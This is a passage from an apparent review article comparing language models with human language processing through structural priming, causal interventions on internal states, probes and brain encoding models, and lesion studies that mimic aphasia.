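The models resembled people more closely in their response to rare structures. Primes had larger effects when the model gave them low probability, or when their verb appeared in its less usual structure. Theories of implicit learning predict this pattern, known as the inverse frequency effect, but the model's weights did not change between prime and target. The effect can therefore arise without lasting learning, which makes it weaker evidence for lasting learning in people.

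Pucci and colleagues tested what models write rather than the probability they assign to a given sentence. They gave seven models a prime followed by the start of a new sentence, such as "The student sent the", and used an automatic classifier to label the completions. Without a prime, the models rarely produced either dative, but they produced the prepositional one more often. Priming increased both. The double-object dative rose more relative to its baseline and the prepositional dative rose more in absolute terms, so which structure primes more strongly depends on the measure. The counts are also rough, because in hand-checked samples from three models, only 50 to 72 per cent of the completions labelled as prepositional datives were labelled correctly.

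### Swapping one direction between sentences

Priming suggests that two sentences share something inside a model but doesn't locate it. Activation patching can locate it roughly, but it replaces a token's whole state, including everything unrelated to structure. A more selective method, distributed alignment search, looks for a single direction in the state and exchanges only the value along that direction. This is a kind of interchange intervention. If b is the state in the sentence that the researcher wants to change, s is the corresponding state in another sentence, and a is a direction of length 1, then:

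new state = b + (s · a − b · a) × a

Suppose each state has only two numbers and the direction a is (0.6, 0.8). If b is (1, 2) and s is (5, 0), their values along a are 2.2 and 3. The swap adds the difference, 0.8, times a to b, which gives the new state (1, 2) + 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.48, 2.64). Its value along a is 3, the same as that of s, and its component at right angles to a is the same as that of b.

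Researchers leave the model unchanged and train the direction *a* until the swap makes the model continue the first sentence as it would continue the second. They can then test the same direction on a different construction. If it still controls the prediction, the model processes the two constructions at least partly in the same way.

### Questions, relative clauses and clefts

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied this method to sentences in which a phrase appears earlier than its usual position. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after the verb the gap. A model should predict the end of the sentence after "I know who the man liked", but an object such as "him" after "I know that the man liked". Boguraev and colleagues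 looked for directions that change the second prediction into the first.

They used seven constructions, including direct and embedded questions, relative clauses ("The boy who the man liked") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). In one experiment, they trained each direction on all the constructions but one, then tested it on the one they had left out. They measured the effect of the swap as a log odds ratio, which is zero if the swap doesn't shift the prediction towards the other sentence's continuation. For Pythia-1.4b, their regression implies these average effects when the swap takes place at the word "the":

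| Tested construction | Filler of the same kind as in training | Filler of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 3.97 | 2.55 |
| Left out of training | 2.45 | 1.83 |

"Kind" here means whether the filler refers to a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). The directions keep much, but not all, of their effect on a construction they were not trained on. Results were similar in two larger Pythia models.

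A direction might achieve this just by making a full stop more likely, so the researchers also tested the directions on pairs of sentences that lead to the same two continuations but contain no filler. One sentence in each pair has a verb like "liked", which needs an object, and the other has a verb like "ran", which doesn't. They also tested subject–verb agreement, which links words over a similar distance. The swaps had significantly smaller effects in both tests, so the directions capture something more specific to fillers and gaps.

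The sharing is only partial, however. At the filler itself, the regression implies an effect of about 4.0 for a familiar construction with the same kind of filler, but only 0.5 for a new construction with the other kind. Boguraev and colleagues compare the advantage of matching fillers to the lexical boost in priming. Directions from short sentences worked at the start of longer ones such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", lost much of their effect around "said" and regained some of it by "liked". Standard grammatical theory does not explain either difference, since it treats the dependency as the same in all these cases.

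Directions from common constructions tended to work on other constructions, and rare constructions tended to respond to directions from others. Relative clauses were one exception. They were the most common construction, with 504 examples in 16,622 sentences of web text, but their directions transferred poorly. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to grammatical differences between relative clauses and the rarer constructions. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and seven constructions are too few to test it properly.

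### Sentences that block the gap

Some structures do not allow a gap. Linguists call them islands because the filler seems to have left its original position stranded. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, but "I know what he looked down and saw" has a similar structure and sounds fine. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) used 33 such phrases from a set that 442 people had rated for acceptability.

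They measured how strongly a model links "what" to a gap by comparing surprisals:

strength of link = [S(object | what) − S(object | that)] − [S(full stop | what) − S(full stop | that)]

If changing "that" to "what" raises the surprisal of an object by 5 bits and lowers the surprisal of a full stop by 5 bits, the strength is the sum of the two changes, 10 bits. If an island prevents the full stop from becoming more likely, the strength is only 5 bits. Across 25 models, the correlation between this measure and people's ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

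The researchers then examined three small models. Directions they had trained on simple sentences such as "I saw what she got" also worked on "I saw what she went back and got". The directions worked better when a model linked "what" to the gap more strongly. This suggests that the models use their ordinary way of handling gaps in these sentences and that islands block it to varying degrees.

To find what causes the blocking, Boguraev and Mahowald trained directions to make the model treat unacceptable sentences like acceptable ones. As a control, they trained other directions on the same sentences with the labels reversed, and subtracted the control's effect. The positions of other sentences along the learned directions correlated with the strength of the model's link to the gap. But the directions may reflect something simpler than islands. The first verb phrases in the acceptable and unacceptable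 training sentences differed so much in meaning that a basic classifier could sort all 16 into the two groups from word vectors alone. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out a cue such as whether the first verb takes an object.

They also ran 100,000 short pieces of text from old books through GPT-2 and measured where the words fell along one direction. Near the acceptable end were phrases like "crept up and stolen", and "to" when it expressed a purpose. Near the other end were phrases like "books and papers", and the words "or" and "nor". They therefore propose that "and" has two meanings, one linking the parts of a single event and the other listing things. They call the analysis noisy and suggest using priming to test the idea in people. If they are right, people should process "went out and got" more like a phrase with "to" than like "drank whiskey and ate".

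### One direction in fifteen languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) asked whether a direction learned in one language also works in others. They studied subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender and embedded questions in four models and 15 languages in all, though not every language has every construction. For example, they trained a direction to make the model treat "the man" as plural in English, then tested whether the same direction also changed the verb form in Italian or Bulgarian.

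Directions transferred between languages significantly better than to the controls in all four models and for all three constructions. One control replaced the correct continuations with arbitrary words, such as "dog" after a singular subject and "run" after a plural one. Another tested each direction on a different construction. Swaps also tended to work with new grammatical continuations, so the directions were not tied to particular words such as "is" and "are".

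Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Similar languages also share more tokens and related words, and the study had too little data to separate these influences. Shared tokens cannot fully explain the transfer, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts. The amount of training text was less closely related to transfer, at least in mGPT, the only model with open training data. A language's transfer to and from others had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.85 with its grammatical similarity to them. The correlation with its amount of training text was about 0.2 for agreement and questions but 0.72 for gender. These figures come from only 7 to 13 languages, so they are very uncertain.

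Transfer between two languages can succeed even if the procedures the model uses for them are only partly the same. English distinguishes singular from plural, while Arabic also has a dual, a form for exactly two. A direction learned in English might change the number of an Arabic noun, but this would not show how the model represents the dual.

### When the search is too flexible

A direction is a simple way to match part of a model's state with a grammatical property, but the model may not store the property so simply. Researchers could search for a more complex match instead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the objection that Millière discusses. It shows that if the match can be arbitrarily complex, researchers can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for a task that the network solves.

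The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different states. The state therefore identifies the whole sentence, even if the model has done nothing useful with it. A sufficiently flexible map can then compute the grammatical property from that state and select a new state that produces the desired output, in which case the algorithm is in the map rather than the model.

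Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They gave Pythia models texts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". When they used a flexible map, swapping internal states produced the predicted answer every time, even in untrained models, which cannot do the task. Linear maps, the kind that distributed alignment search uses, came close to that result only in a fully trained model.

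*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causally relevant property non-linearly. This supports the use of single directions in the studies of gaps and agreement, but it doesn't settle whether models store grammar that way. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some neural networks store information non-linearly, so a researcher who searches only for single directions might miss a property that the model uses.

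Controls can catch some false matches. If a search succeeds equally well with arbitrary labels, it has probably fitted the labels rather than found something in the model. Researchers can also run the search on an untrained copy of the model, which is useful even for linear methods because they sometimes score above chance on random networks. Transfer to a construction or language left out of the training is stronger evidence, because a direction that only fits its training sentences should fail there. But the new sentences may share a superficial property with the old ones, so this test needs controls like the one with "liked" and "ran".

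### Using both methods on the same sentences

Priming needs no trained map and works on people as well as models, but researchers have to infer the shared representation from behaviour. Swapping internal states tests for that representation directly, but researchers can only do it in a model.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) come closest to combining priming with the swapping of internal states, in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. They ran Llama models on sequences of dative sentences with the same verb and structure and saved the state at the last verb. Then they added an average of these states to the model's state at the verb of a new sentence that had no prime. In Llama-2-13B, states from layer 15 upwards reproduced priming for all 22 target verbs. States from prepositional primes made the prepositional dative more likely, and states from double-object primes made it less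 likely. States from layer 10 did not reliably have this effect.

Zhou and colleagues also found a direction that reflects how strongly the prime's verb favours one dative over the other. Reversing the values along this direction reversed the relation between the verb's preference and the size of the model's shift. The saved states also carried information about how unexpected the prime's structure was for its verb. The learning account requires unexpected primes to be more effective, but adding the saved states to a new sentence did not produce this pattern. The inverse frequency effect in these models must therefore involve more than the saved states.

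That experiment uses the state to produce priming in a model, but it does not test whether constructions that share a direction in a model also prime each other in people. Nobody appears to have compared the two using the same sentences. Boguraev and colleagues propose a version of this test for bilingual speakers, predicting stronger priming between languages that show more transfer in a model. The prediction is less clear for English constructions, because frequent constructions were the better sources of transfer in the Pythia models, while rare structures are the stronger primes in people. An experimenter would have to account for frequency before treating a mismatch between transfer in models and priming in people as evidence that the two organise grammar differently.

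## Probes and models of brain recordings

Probes and encoding models are the same kind of regression on a language model's internal states. A probe predicts a property of the text, while an encoding model predicts a brain recording. Researchers fit both on one part of the data and test them on another.

### One procedure, two examples

The regression multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. Like the regressions that Tsipidi and colleagues fitted to reading times, it usually penalises large weights. A common form, ridge regression, finds the weights that minimise

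sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero.

Suppose each state has only two numbers, and a probe has learned the weights 0.8 and −0.2 from sentences labelled +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. If the state at the end of "The keys to the cabinet" is (1.5, 0.5), the probe's output is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1. This is above zero, so the probe classifies the subject as plural. The probe's score is the percentage of new sentences it classifies correctly.

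Replacing the labels with the strength of a brain signal turns the probe into an encoding model. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, used recordings from nine people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of the cortex for medical reasons. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words, and the researchers ran the same words through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Each regression covers one layer, one electrode and one delay, such as 150 milliseconds after the start of a word:

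1. Take the layer's state for every word and compress it to 50 numbers.
2. Take the electrode's activity at that delay, averaged over 200 milliseconds.
3. Fit the weights on nine tenths of the words and predict the activity for the remaining tenth.
4. Repeat until every word has a prediction, then correlate the predicted activity with the recorded activity.

They tested 161 delays, from two seconds before the word to two seconds after it, so each electrode has 48 × 161 = 7,728 scores.

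### The noise ceiling

Brain recordings contain noise that no model could predict, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, generally estimate it by predicting one person's responses from everyone else's, then extrapolating to an infinitely large group. They divide the model's score by the result:

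normalised score = model's correlation ÷ noise ceiling

If a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.32, the normalised score is 0.75. A model that scores 1 predicts a person's responses as well as other people's responses do, but it can still leave most of the variation in the recordings unexplained.

The ceiling also includes everything that people's responses have in common, whether or not it relates to language. For example, if everyone's brain activity rises over the course of a passage, a model can improve its score by predicting that rise.

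### What encoding models have found

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf and colleagues, 2021), the study that shaped this field, tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main results. GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings best and accounted for 100 per cent of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting the recordings. Even untrained transformers, with random weights, predicted the recordings surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took the first two results as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language, and the third as a sign that the transformer's design might itself be brain-like.

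In 2022, Goldstein's group reported more direct signs of prediction. Listeners' brains showed activity related to the next word before they heard it, and responded more strongly when the word was surprising.

In a 2025 study, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether the order of a model's layers matches the order of events in the brain. For each layer, they found the delay at which its states best predicted the recordings, then correlated this delay with the layer's number. The correlation was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that includes Broca's area, and 0.92 and 0.93 in two areas of the temporal lobe. An area near the auditory cortex showed no such order. At the tip of the temporal lobe, the first layer fitted best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after.

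This pattern is much cleaner than the one linking layers to reading times, and it also appeared with Llama 2. However, the correlations are less precise than they look, because neighbouring layers have similar states and so tend to peak at similar delays. The researchers also considered a trivial explanation, that early layers represent the previous word, late layers the current word, and the rest a blend of the two. To test this, they built 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order than the artificial ones.

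That result rules out simple blending. But deeper layers also draw on more context, as the studies of reading times found, and the brain could bring in context gradually without going through the same steps as the model. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a transformer spreads its processing over layers, while the brain appears to run a similar sequence over time within one area. They suggest that stacked recurrent networks might be a better model. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025) studied the order of computations in 17 models, using recordings from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. They conclude that increasing a model's size and context brings its sequence closer to the brain's.

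### How the match changes during training

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared eight Pythia models, each saved at 34 points in training, with five sets of recordings from the brain's language network. This network consists of the areas of the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond more to sentences than to material such as lists of non-words. The match between the models and the recordings barely changed during the first 128 million training tokens, rose sharply to a peak by about 8 billion, and then mostly levelled off for the remaining 290 billion or so.

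AlKhamissi and colleagues compared this curve with two kinds of ability. They measured formal competence, which is knowledge of grammar, with two collections of tests such as minimal pairs. They measured functional competence, which is the use of language with knowledge and reasoning, with six tests, including science questions and common-sense problems. Formal competence followed the match with the brain significantly more closely than functional competence did, which kept improving after the match had levelled off. The researchers conclude that the language network mainly represents the formal side of language.

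Two similar curves are not enough to support that conclusion, because anything a model learns early and then stops improving at would follow the match closely. The match also began to rise before the grammar scores did, which is hard to explain if grammar drives it. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss the gradual beginnings of grammatical knowledge because they mark each answer as right or wrong.

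Other studies of training give partial support. Language mostly involves the left side of the brain, and *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found that a model's advantage in predicting activity on the left side over the right grew along with its grammar scores, but not with its arithmetic scores. The result held in English, French and Chinese. Both the grammar scores and the asymmetry developed later in French and Chinese, which the model had seen less of. This shared delay makes a coincidence of timing less likely. By contrast, *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) reports that the match with the brain fluctuates through distinct phases during training instead of simply rising.

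Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the same number of units from every model, by default the 128 that responded most selectively to language, and found that size did not reliably predict the match with brain recordings. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that bigger models predicted recordings from cortical electrodes better. A bigger model usually has more numbers in each state, which gives a regression more features to use. But the studies also used different recordings, so the number of features may not be the whole reason for the disagreement.

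### Decodable information and what a system uses

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. An untrained network is an extreme example. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) explains how a regression can read the length of a sentence from a GPT-2 XL with random weights. The network's activation function turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so longer sentences give larger totals when researchers add up the states of all the tokens. The network cannot be using sentence length to understand anything, and the researchers made the length easy to read by adding up the states.

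The probe can also do the work itself. If it learns that "keys" and "tables" are plural and "cabinet" is singular, it can succeed by recognising words, even if the model has not represented number in any general form. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, for example 1 for "keys" and 0 for "tables", and trains the same probe to predict those labels. They have no basis in grammar, so the probe can only memorise them:

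selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on the control task, we learn little about the model. A control score of 60 per cent would make the same result much better evidence that the model's states represent number.

A control task still cannot show that the model uses the information. Showing that requires an intervention, such as Hanna and Mueller's clamping of subject and object detectors. These criticisms have affected what researchers do. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of bidirectional models like BERT in 2022 and 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of probing appeared.

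A good fit from an encoding model shows that a language model's states and a brain recording share some information. It doesn't show that the language model uses that information to predict words, or that the brain uses it to understand them.

Researchers cannot clamp a feature in a healthy brain, but they can choose what the person reads. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a language model to choose sentences that should produce an especially strong or weak response in the language network, and the sentences did raise and lower the response. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) describes the study as causal evidence that the model and the brain share representational structure.

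This is stronger evidence than a fit to existing recordings, because the researchers correctly predicted responses to new sentences. But they intervened on the sentences, not on a representation inside the brain. If the language network is sensitive to unusual sentences, an encoding model that captured only how unusual a sentence is could still be used to choose sentences that produce strong and weak responses, even if the two systems shared nothing else. The study shows that something the model represents correlates with a cause of the brain's response, but not which of the model's many features that is.

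### How the test data can inflate a score

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets from Schrimpf and colleagues' 2021 study. In the largest, ten people had their brains scanned while they read passages of three or four sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the training and test data at random, so a regression might be trained on the second and fourth sentences of a passage and tested on the third.

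This is a problem because brain signals change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the response to the third sentence tends to resemble the responses just before and after it. A regression can therefore predict that response fairly well even if the model's states encode only that the three sentences were close together.

To see how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about words. It gives similar vectors to items close together in the same passage, sentence or story, and unrelated vectors to items from different ones. With random splits, it predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets. They then held out whole passages, sentences or stories (contiguous splits). The wordless model's score fell to zero, as it had to by design, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but remained above zero.

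The choice of split also changed which layers looked most brain-like. For the passages, random splits favored the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL, while contiguous splits favored the middle layers.

The method of combining word states had a similar influence. A scan covers a whole sentence, so researchers have to combine the states of its words, and many use only the state of the last one. With that method, next-token models significantly outperformed two-sided models in 51 per cent of comparisons on the passages. When the states were averaged or added up instead, the figure was below 10 per cent.

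The central result of the 2021 study was that models better at predicting the next word also predicted brain recordings better. With contiguous splits, this correlation was significant only when the comparison included models that give a word the same vector in every context. Those models did worse on both measures, which was enough to create the correlation.

### Length, position and word meaning

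Contiguous splits do not remove properties that differ systematically between sentences, such as length. To measure how much these explain, Hadidi and colleagues asked what GPT-2 XL adds to a regression that already contains simple features:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of simple features) ÷ R² of the language model

Here R² is the proportion of variation in new recordings that a regression explains. If R² is 0.040 for GPT-2 XL alone, 0.030 for the simple features alone and 0.036 for both together, GPT-2 XL adds only 0.006 to what the simple features explain. The simple features then account for 1 − 0.006 ÷ 0.040 = 85 per cent of what GPT-2 XL explains.

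The simple features were the position of a word or sentence in the text and the number of words in each measurement. For the passages, the researchers also included GloVe, a set of vectors that represent word meanings regardless of context. The table compares these features with the wordless model.

| Recordings | Share accounted for by closeness in time (random splits) | Share accounted for by simple features (contiguous splits) |
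|---|---|---|
| Passages, brain scans | over 80% | over 85% |
| Single sentences, cortical electrodes | over 50% | over 80% |
| Stories, brain scans | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

In every dataset, position and number of words accounted for more than 98 per cent of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could explain of the brain recordings. This removes the main reason to think that the transformer's design is brain-like before training.

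Feghhi and colleagues tested how much of trained GPT-2 XL's fit to the passage data simpler features could account for, adding the features one at a time. The model explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in the recordings. Sentence length and position accounted for 39 per cent of that explained variation in one of the two experiments and 61 per cent in the other. Adding word meanings raised these shares to 81 and 90 per cent. Adding sentence structure and the intended sense of each word, such as "mouse" the animal, raised them to 90 and 98 per cent. Little of the fit therefore depended on the contextual processing that distinguishes a language model from a list of words.

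However, the effect of position may partly reflect language processing. In the single-sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the person builds up the meaning of the sentence. A regression that removes the effect of position also removes any part of this build-up that closely follows position. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the brain is responding to position or to linguistic content that varies with it. Their results show that these recordings cannot support claims that the brain and the model share grammar or meaning, but do not rule out that they do.

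### How defenders reply

AlKhamissi and colleagues accept the criticism of random splits, so they hold out entire topics or stories. This halved the scores of trained models on the passage data. They also report that trained models scored higher on the real text than on random tokens, so the scores partly reflect the text.

In their tests, untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones. They attribute this to how a transformer combines information across words, because networks that saw only the last word did worse, and networks with both attention and position information did best. But a network needs these same two components to track where a word is and how many came before it, so their result also fits the UCLA group's explanation. The UCLA analysis did not include two of their datasets, so position and length may explain less there.

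*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations between model states and brain recordings remain when researchers compress the states or use new similarity measures, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. If position alone explained the fit, a transformer trained on something else should fit just as well. This specificity is hard to reconcile with the scores of untrained models, unless the measures differ in how much they reward position.

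Hadidi and colleagues do not reject encoding models in general. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and found that only one used random splits and many controlled for at least some confounds. The three datasets are also small, with five to ten people each. Feghhi and colleagues point out that language models might outperform simple features by much more in datasets with many hours of recordings per person.

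### Prediction or general features

Even if a model's fit to brain recordings survived every control, it would not show that the brain predicts words as a language model does. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argued in 2023 that models match the brain because both represent similar features of language, not because both have the goal of predicting it. A network that learns to predict words has to represent their meanings and grammatical roles, but any system that understands language might need to represent these, whether or not it predicts words.

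*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in each of three languages, Mandarin, English and French, but that surprisal did not follow the same pattern across layers as brain scores. One might expect the two patterns to match if prediction explained the fit. AlKhamissi and colleagues likewise found that a model's success at predicting text tracked its match with the brain only for the first 2 billion tokens of training.

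Hadidi and colleagues note, however, that studies with longer and more natural stories often find that models that predict better also fit the brain better. This correlation does not count against Antonello and Huth, because a model that predicts better probably also represents more features. Ranking models by score can also put the wrong model first, as Avitan and Golan (2025) showed with vision models in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They generated artificial human judgements from each of 20 models, then fitted all 20 to see whether the model that had generated the judgements scored best. It did not always, because a flexible regression can make the wrong model fit well.

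Some researchers have therefore studied what explains the overall score. *Back to the Feature* examines which of the numbers in a model's states contribute to the fit. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the fit failed mostly in passages that involve social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on these subjects improved its match with the brain. This is consistent with Antonello and Huth's account, since the training gave the model new features to represent. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers could show that the model had not also become better at predicting the words of the stories.

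## Damage to brains and to models

Brain recordings show which areas are active while someone understands a sentence, but not which areas the person needs. Neuropsychologists infer which areas are needed from what people can no longer do after brain damage. Interpretability researchers make similar inferences about a language model by ablating part of it. In 2026 three groups compared the errors of damaged models with those of people with aphasia.

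### From damage to function

Suppose that after a stroke a patient understands "The dog chased the cat" but not "The cat was chased by the dog". The stroke may have destroyed an area that handles passive sentences, but the same pattern could arise if passives are simply harder. If an active sentence takes 40 per cent of the capacity of a single all-purpose system and a passive one takes 70 per cent, a patient left with 60 per cent will still understand the active sentence but not the passive one.

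Suppose another patient understands passives but not actives. Damage to that all-purpose system could not cause this, because any capacity that is enough for a passive is also enough for an active. Two patients with opposite deficits form a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists give it more weight than a single deficit because it rules out the explanation that one task is harder than the other.

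A double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain has a separate module for each ability. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1993 in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice damaged small neural networks to varying degrees and produced opposite deficits, although the networks had no separate modules.

The best-known claim of this kind about language is that it is separate from thought. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) summarises studies of people with damage confined to the brain's language areas. These people had badly impaired language but could largely still do arithmetic, reason and work out what others believe. This is only a single dissociation, but a difference in difficulty is a poor explanation for it, since arithmetic is hardly easier than everyday conversation.

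### Stroke damage and ablation

A stroke damages whatever tissue loses its blood supply, which can include neighbouring areas with different functions. Researchers have usually never tested the patient before the stroke. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that the main alternative in people is magnetic stimulation through the skull, which is too coarse to target particular neurons. In a model, researchers can ablate one part at a time and test every damaged version on the same sentences.

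Brains also recover to some extent. The patients in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) were, on average, almost four years past their strokes. Their errors therefore reflect how the rest of the brain had adapted as well as what the stroke destroyed. An ablated model stays as it is unless someone trains it again. Yang and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which retraining the surviving parts of a model partly restored its language. Most comparisons omit retraining, so they compare a freshly damaged model with a person who has had years to adapt.

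### Units that respond to language

AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a counterpart of the language network in 18 language models, using the localizer test that neuroscientists use to find that network in a person's brain. They ran 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words through each model and recorded every unit, meaning each number in the state after each layer. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total. The researchers then selected the 1 per cent of each model's units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with non-words.

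They then set these units to zero in ten of the models and give examples from five. Before the damage, all five continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Afterwards, one repeated the word "fool" and others produced fragments. Removing the same number of random units left the continuation intact in nearly every example. Even removing 0.125 per cent of the units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while removing random units had little effect.

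The localizer worked less well for other abilities. Neuroscientists also have tests that locate the brain networks for demanding tasks and for thinking about other people's minds. AlKhamissi and colleagues used these tests to choose units in the models, but removing the units caused a specific loss in reasoning in only three models and in social inference in only four.

Hanna and colleagues doubt that the language units form a language network. Some units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to pick these units, while a random sample will mostly miss them. Models depend on them so heavily that storing their values imprecisely can severely damage performance. The localizer may therefore have found units that the model needs for everything. A model that only repeats "fool" would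 presumably fail at arithmetic too, whereas the patients with damaged language areas could still do it.

### Separate circuits for grammar

*The LLM Language Network* picks out units by what they respond to, whereas Hanna and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that a task needs. They were testing an idea from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), that models might reason better if they kept reasoning separate from grammar, as the brain seems to. They used five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word, and five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital and tracking the contents of boxes. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

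They measured how much two circuits overlap by dividing the number of connections they share by the number in either:

overlap = shared connections ÷ connections in at least one of the circuits

Across five models with two to eight billion parameters, the circuits for one formal and one functional task had a median overlap of 0.11. Two circuits with 100 and 150 connections would overlap this much if they shared 25 of their 225 distinct connections. If grammar had its own network, the circuits for two formal tasks should overlap much more, but their median was only 0.15. The brain's language network, by contrast, responds to both grammar and word meaning.

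A second test gave a different result. The researchers used the circuit for one task to perform another, while the rest of the model received states from a misleading prompt. The median circuit for a formal task reproduced 11 per cent of the model's performance on another formal task. When one task was formal and the other functional, the medians were 1 and 5 per cent, depending on which task supplied the circuit. All three figures are low, but when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate group. Hanna and colleagues conclude that grammatical tasks may share mechanisms even though no single part of the model handles them all.

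The choice of tasks probably affects how much sharing a study finds. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) reports much more sharing, but all of its tasks concern agreement. Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks also included knowing that roses are a type of flower, which has little in common with choosing a verb form.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. They divided the functional tasks into formal, physical and social reasoning, because different brain networks support them. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons in the feed-forward layers. They then replaced those neurons' activations with values from another version of the problem and tested the model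 on every other task.

| Neurons important for | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Damage to the language neurons caused grammatical errors but mostly spared physical reasoning, while damage to the physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This comes close to a double dissociation. Before the damage, the models' average accuracy on each kind of task was between 81 and 85 per cent, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the pattern.

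Tasks of the same kind also share vocabulary, so the neurons might just be responding to words about people or objects. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents word meanings but cannot do the reasoning tasks. This analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. That makes vocabulary a less likely explanation, though GPT-2's representations of meaning are much cruder than those of a model hundreds of times its size.

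The two studies of circuits conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Han and colleagues' models, two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9 per cent of their most important neurons, close to the 0.15 that Hanna and colleagues found for formal tasks. The results differ mainly for tasks of different kinds, which shared only 3.0 per cent in Han and colleagues' models. Hanna and colleagues counted everything a model needs to perform a task, including feed-forward parts that appeared in every circuit, whereas counting only the most important neurons, as Han and colleagues did, leaves out many of these shared parts. Han and colleagues' models were also larger and may be more specialised.

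### Lesions that target a type of aphasia

People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort, in short utterances that lack grammatical words, but understand speech relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to produce both patterns in two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo is an ordinary transformer. OLMoE replaces the feed-forward part of each layer with 64 smaller networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token.

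To choose what to damage, the researchers trained copies of each model on transcripts of people with one of the two types of aphasia. They added up how strongly this training acted on each component and ranked the components by the total. Then, in the original models, they damaged the top-ranked components, up to 2 per cent of all components, by either setting their output to zero or replacing their weights with random numbers. In OLMoE, 2 per cent is about 20 of the 1,024 experts.

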